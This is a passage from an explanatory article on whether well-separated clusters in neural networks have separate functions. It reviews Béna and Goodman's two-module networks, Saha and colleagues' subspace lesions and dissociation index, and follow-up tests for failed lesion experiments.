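Tuning the matching community changed the weights more than tuning the random set did, but it did not significantly improve accuracy over the random set. Tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy in all three models. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that knowledge in language models is distributed rather than strictly modular.

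That is a broad conclusion to draw from this test. Further training measures whether a part can learn to improve on a task, which it may do even if the original model performs that task elsewhere. The random matrices were also unusually similar to the ones they replaced, because the control used the same kinds of attention matrix from one or two layers away, and these may have nearly the same function. The comparison could therefore miss a real division between distant layers. With 100 validation questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so small advantages would be hard to detect.

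The result counts against using these communities to choose which parts of a model to train, but it has little bearing on small groups of neurons. The six neurons for "an" are in six different layers, each with more than 14,000 neurons. A method that treats each matrix as a single point could not separate them from their neighbors.

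## Why a well-separated cluster can lack a separate function

When a cluster in an ordinary trained network fails a lesion or coherence test, the cause is hard to identify because the researcher doesn't control how much information the clusters exchange or how the network divides its work. Two studies of small networks with known tasks make the causes easier to see. In one, modules that looked well separated still exchanged enough information to do each other's work. In the other, the network had separate functions, but each was spread over neurons that also served the other function.

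### Two modules with adjustable connections

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built recurrent networks from two modules, each with 25 densely connected neurons. Between the modules, 625 connections were possible in each direction, and the researchers chose what fraction p of them existed. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the network ran for two to five time steps.

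The correct answer is always one of the two digits. It is the digit in one position if both digits are odd or both are even, and the digit in the other position if one is odd and the other is even. This task suits a division of labor because each module can recognize its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module: whether the other digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured structural separation with a standard quantity called Q. It is the share of connections that stay inside a module minus the share expected if the connections were random, which is one half for two equal modules:

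Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The table shows what this formula gives for different numbers of connections.

| Connections in each direction, out of 625 | Q | Share of all connections that run between modules |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0 | 50% |
| 69 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.2% |

If all connections have equal strength, the last column is also the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. A network with 69 connections in each direction is therefore better separated than the six-neuron example at the start, which had 15%.

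### Three measures of specialization

To measure function, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and asked how closely each module was linked to each digit. They did this in three ways:

- **Probing:** They trained a new network to name a digit from the activity of one module alone. A specialized module allows high accuracy on one digit and low accuracy on the other.
- **Ablation:** They trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then masked one module. Masking a specialized module ruins accuracy on only one digit.
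- **Correlation:** They compared a module's activity for pairs of inputs that share one digit. Activity in a specialized module stays similar when its own digit stays the same, even if the other digit changes.

Each measure is rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialization is its link to one digit minus its link to the other, and the network's score is half the absolute difference between the two modules' specializations. Suppose a probe of each module correctly identifies that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled links are 0.94 and 0.56, so the network's score is about 0.39. If the probes did no better than guessing on the other digit, the score would be 0.94.

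On all three measures, the modules specialized only weakly even with Q above 0.4, and the scores rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. By the formula, a Q of 0.4 already means that about eight in nine of the possible connections between the modules are missing. Béna and Goodman give no single cutoff, but specialization appears where very few of these connections remain.

A likely reason is that each connection carries a number at every time step, so 69 of them can transmit much more than one bit. The training doesn't discourage a module from using this capacity to pass on the whole digit. Q also counts connections regardless of weight, although a few strong ones can carry a lot of information. Some of these networks might score as less separated if the graph were weighted by connection strength, as in the image-classifier studies.

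Probing detects information a module holds whether or not the network uses it, and the ablation measure relies on a readout trained afterward. A module could therefore hold a trace of the other digit that plays no part in the parity task. Lesioning parts of the network while it performs that task would show how much of the apparent mixing affects performance.

Béna and Goodman imposed the separation before training, whereas clustering looks for separation in a network that has already been trained. They found that the imposed separation did not create separate functions. A cluster that emerges during training might have formed because its neurons work together, so structure and function could match more often. The result therefore shows that separate structure does not guarantee separate function, but not how often the two fail to match in ordinary networks. *On the Specialization of Neural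 Modules* makes the related theoretical point that modules built into a network need not specialize during training.

### What limited resources changed

Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them, and the relationship between the two digits. Specialization was strongest when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered depended on the design.

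When each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, since a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules began to specialize once they were too small for either to recognize both digits alone. Specialization was weaker overall in this design. A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output increased specialization, possibly because it left more of the processing to the modules.

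Specialization also depended on the inputs. The modules did not specialize if the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave a good deal of information about the other. Drawing the two inputs from separate sets of letters helped the modules specialize.

All three measures missed one form of specialization. In some networks, each module had its own output, and the module with the largest output value gave the answer. These networks often developed one module that made the decisions, while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored low for specialization even though the two modules did different jobs. A test that uses the wrong sub-tasks can therefore miss a division of labor.

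Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling afterward, presumably because further exchange remained useful. When one digit appeared before the other, the module whose digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the digit already present. A lesion that lasts for the whole run averages over such changes, so it can miss a function that a module performs only briefly. Lesioning the module at each time step in turn would reveal such a function.

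### Functions that cut across neurons

Béna and Goodman looked for functions only in the two modules they built, and they point out that specialized structures may exist elsewhere in the network. Such structures need not be sets of neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network performs two yes-or-no tasks. It answers "yes" to task A if the sum of the two outputs is positive, and "yes" to task B if neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's is positive. The sum and the difference are each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, so each neuron outputs 1, 0 or −1. If the sum or difference becomes zero, the network guesses the answer to the corresponding task.

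| Removed | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The sum | 50% | 100% |
| The difference | 100% | 50% |

With neuron 1 set to zero, the network's output depends entirely on neuron 2, which outputs zero on half the inputs. On those inputs the network performs at chance on both tasks, and on the other half it still gets both right. Lesioning neuron 2 has the same effect, so a researcher who lesioned only neurons would see no specialization.

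To remove the sum, we subtract the average of the two outputs from each output. Outputs of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero but have the same difference as before. Performance on task A falls to chance, while performance on task B is unchanged. The two functions are completely separate, but each depends on a weighted combination of both neurons. If we plot neuron 1's output against neuron 2's, these combinations are the two diagonal directions. No algorithm that assigns whole neurons to clusters can find them, no matter how good its graph is.

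### Three levels of modularity and an index

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in real networks. They distinguish three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before it:

- **Unit level:** Different sets of neurons serve different tasks.
- **Orthogonal level:** The tasks separate after a rotation, which keeps all distances and right angles, as in the two-neuron example.
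- **Linear level:** The tasks separate after a general linear map, which may also stretch and slant the space, within a limit.

At every level, the transformed activity consists of a subspace (a set of directions) for task A, another for task B, and a residual for everything else. To lesion a subspace in a recurrent network, the program transforms the outputs of all the neurons into the new coordinates at each time step, sets that subspace's coordinates to zero, transforms the result back into neuron outputs, and lets the network continue.

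Saha and colleagues summarize the effects of two lesions in a double-dissociation index:

index = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy that the two lesions cause on their own tasks, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops they cause on each other's tasks. If the lesions lower accuracy by 0.40 and 0.35 on their own tasks and by 0.02 and 0.03 on the other tasks, the index is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. In the two-neuron example, the index is 0 for the neurons and 0.50 for their sum and difference.

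The index is strict because it compares the weaker intended effect with the worse side effect. It is 0 when neither lesion has an effect, when both ruin performance on everything, and when side effects exceed the intended effects. Readers need to see the four drops alongside the index to tell these cases apart.

### Anti and DM1

The main experiment used recurrent networks with 256 neurons, trained on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger.

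They trained some networks with softplus neurons, whose output has no upper limit, and others with tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Both kinds learned every task to above 95% accuracy. At the unit level, they ranked neurons by how much more their activity varied during Anti than during DM1, then lesioned the neurons at each end of the ranking. For the other levels, they trained a map so that a simple readout could produce each task's answers from that task's subspace alone. They then lesioned the subspaces on 500 new trials per task.

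| Level | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Lesioning whole neurons separates the tasks in the softplus network. In the tanh network, these lesions show no separation, but the same tasks separate clearly after a rotation.

The comparison in the tanh network slightly favors the rotation, because the rotation was trained while the neurons were chosen by a simple ranking. When Saha and colleagues also trained the choice of neurons, the index rose only to 0.08, so the gap remains. The values for the linear map may be somewhat too high, since they match the highest found across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the study tried. But with 500 trials, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 2 percentage points, so choosing the highest-scoring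 setting can't explain an index of 0.47.

In the softplus column, the index falls from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with linear maps. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low index can mean that the search failed.

A second experiment separated functions that run at the same time. The network receives evidence about motion and color on every trial, and a context signal determines which one to report. Rotations revealed almost no dissociation, but general linear maps revealed one. The table shows average accuracy over ten networks; guessing would give 50%.

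| Lesion | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduces motion judgments to chance and barely affects color judgments. Lesioning the residual harms both tasks about equally, so the two tasks also share some of the network's resources.

### Can a learned map manufacture the separation?

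Suppose task A depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and task B on neuron 1 alone. A linear map can set neuron 2 to the negative of neuron 1, which makes the sum zero and leaves neuron 1 unchanged. The same method works for any two readouts that are not multiples of each other. If a later layer read the activity only once, a linear map could therefore separate almost any two tasks, whether or not the network processed them separately.

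The limit on stretching excludes some of these solutions. For example, if task A depended on neuron 1 plus a hundredth of neuron 2, removing that combined signal while preserving neuron 1 would require setting neuron 2 to −100 times neuron 1. The recurrent networks are also a harder test than a single readout, because the altered activity feeds back at every step and can restore the removed signal or disrupt the other task. Running the lesioned network on new trials shows whether the separation holds.

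Saha and colleagues added three controls:

- For each of the ten motion-and-color networks, they tested 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned map but in different directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
- They trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers among trials. The index averaged 0.010.
- They tried to separate tasks that share a computation. DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli never scored above 0.052 in either kind of network. DM1 and a version with a distracting second input never scored above 0.048.

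The third control, which uses overlapping tasks, is the most informative because it is the only one that gives the training two real functions to separate. The random maps and shuffled answers show that flexibility alone and fitting to noise don't produce a dissociation. The procedure failed to separate the overlapping tasks even under its most favorable settings, which is good evidence that the separation of Anti and DM1 comes from the network.

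It is still a separation between tasks, and Plaut's warning against naming a part after the task that suffers when it is damaged applies to subspaces too. The maps show that separable functions exist, but because they depend on task labels, they don't offer a way to discover unknown functions, which is the main reason to use clustering.

### Images and sentences: retrieval instead of lesions

For vision and language models, the paper's main evidence is retrieval, though its abstract also describes dissociations "under subspace ablation". Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate the content of an image from its artistic style, then looked up each test image's nearest neighbors in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the neighbors shared the image's style 16.1 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and shared its content 5.3 times as often in the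 content subspace as in the style subspace. With whole coordinates instead of a general linear map, both ratios were close to 1, meaning no separation. The ResNets they tested showed little separation of style under any map.

The same method separated grammar from meaning in language models, and linear maps again worked much better than sets of whole coordinates. Shuffling the labels removed the separation in Swin-Base, so the map had not simply imposed arbitrary categories on the images.

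Retrieval shows that two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. In the motion-and-color networks, an older method had found one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted the color signal, each accounting for about 77% of the variation. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap for vision models and suggest testing whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgments. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that subspaces have separate functions comes from small recurrent networks.

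### What a failed test can mean

A failed lesion test has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit: the functions lie in combinations of neurons | Learn subspaces for two tasks and lesion them on new data | Subspaces dissociate, but no set of whole neurons does |
| Wrong partition: other groups of neurons carry the functions | Choose neurons by their relevance to each task and lesion them on new data | The chosen neurons dissociate, but the clusters do not |
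| Hidden redundancy: other parts make up for the loss | Lesion the cluster together with possible backups | The joint lesion does much more damage than the separate ones combined |
| No specialization for these tasks | Run all three tests, and repeat them on a network known to specialize | They find nothing here but succeed in the other network |

If lesioning a cluster changes almost nothing, the first explanation to check is redundancy, including the self-repair seen in language models. Another is that the network doesn't need the cluster. Lesioning the cluster together with its suspected backup can distinguish these explanations, because losing both should do more damage than the two separate lesions combined if one backs up the other. This test needs a control, since accuracy may hold up under small amounts of damage and then collapse even without backups. Lesioning the cluster together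 with random groups that do about as much damage on their own as the suspected backup would show how much of the extra damage is specific to that backup.

If the lesion harms every task, the cluster may do shared work or mix neurons that serve different tasks. Selecting neurons by task relevance takes less compute than learning subspaces, so it makes sense to try it first. If it succeeds, the problem is the clustering, and a different graph or number of clusters might recover the groups. If it fails, the next step is to learn subspaces. Neuron sets and subspaces should have the same number of dimensions and the same training objective, so that only the freedom to combine neurons differs. Individual neurons were the wrong unit in the tanh network, where the score was 0.08 for trained sets of neurons and 0.37 after a rotation.

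The absence of specialization is the hardest explanation to establish because it relies on every other test failing. Researchers can check the procedure on a network with known specialization, such as one of Béna and Goodman's networks with a single connection in each direction, or the softplus network for Anti and DM1. They also need to test several task pairs. Testing only DM1 and its delayed version in that softplus network would have given an index near zero, and a researcher might have concluded that the network had no specialized parts.

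In VGG-16, for example, removing the important subclusters harmed the classes more evenly than removing random groups did. Redundancy is unlikely to explain this, since removing the subclusters did unusually large damage. A useful next experiment would select channels by their relevance to animals or vehicles on half the images, then lesion them and test on the other half. If those channels also failed to dissociate, the same images could be used to look for subspaces.
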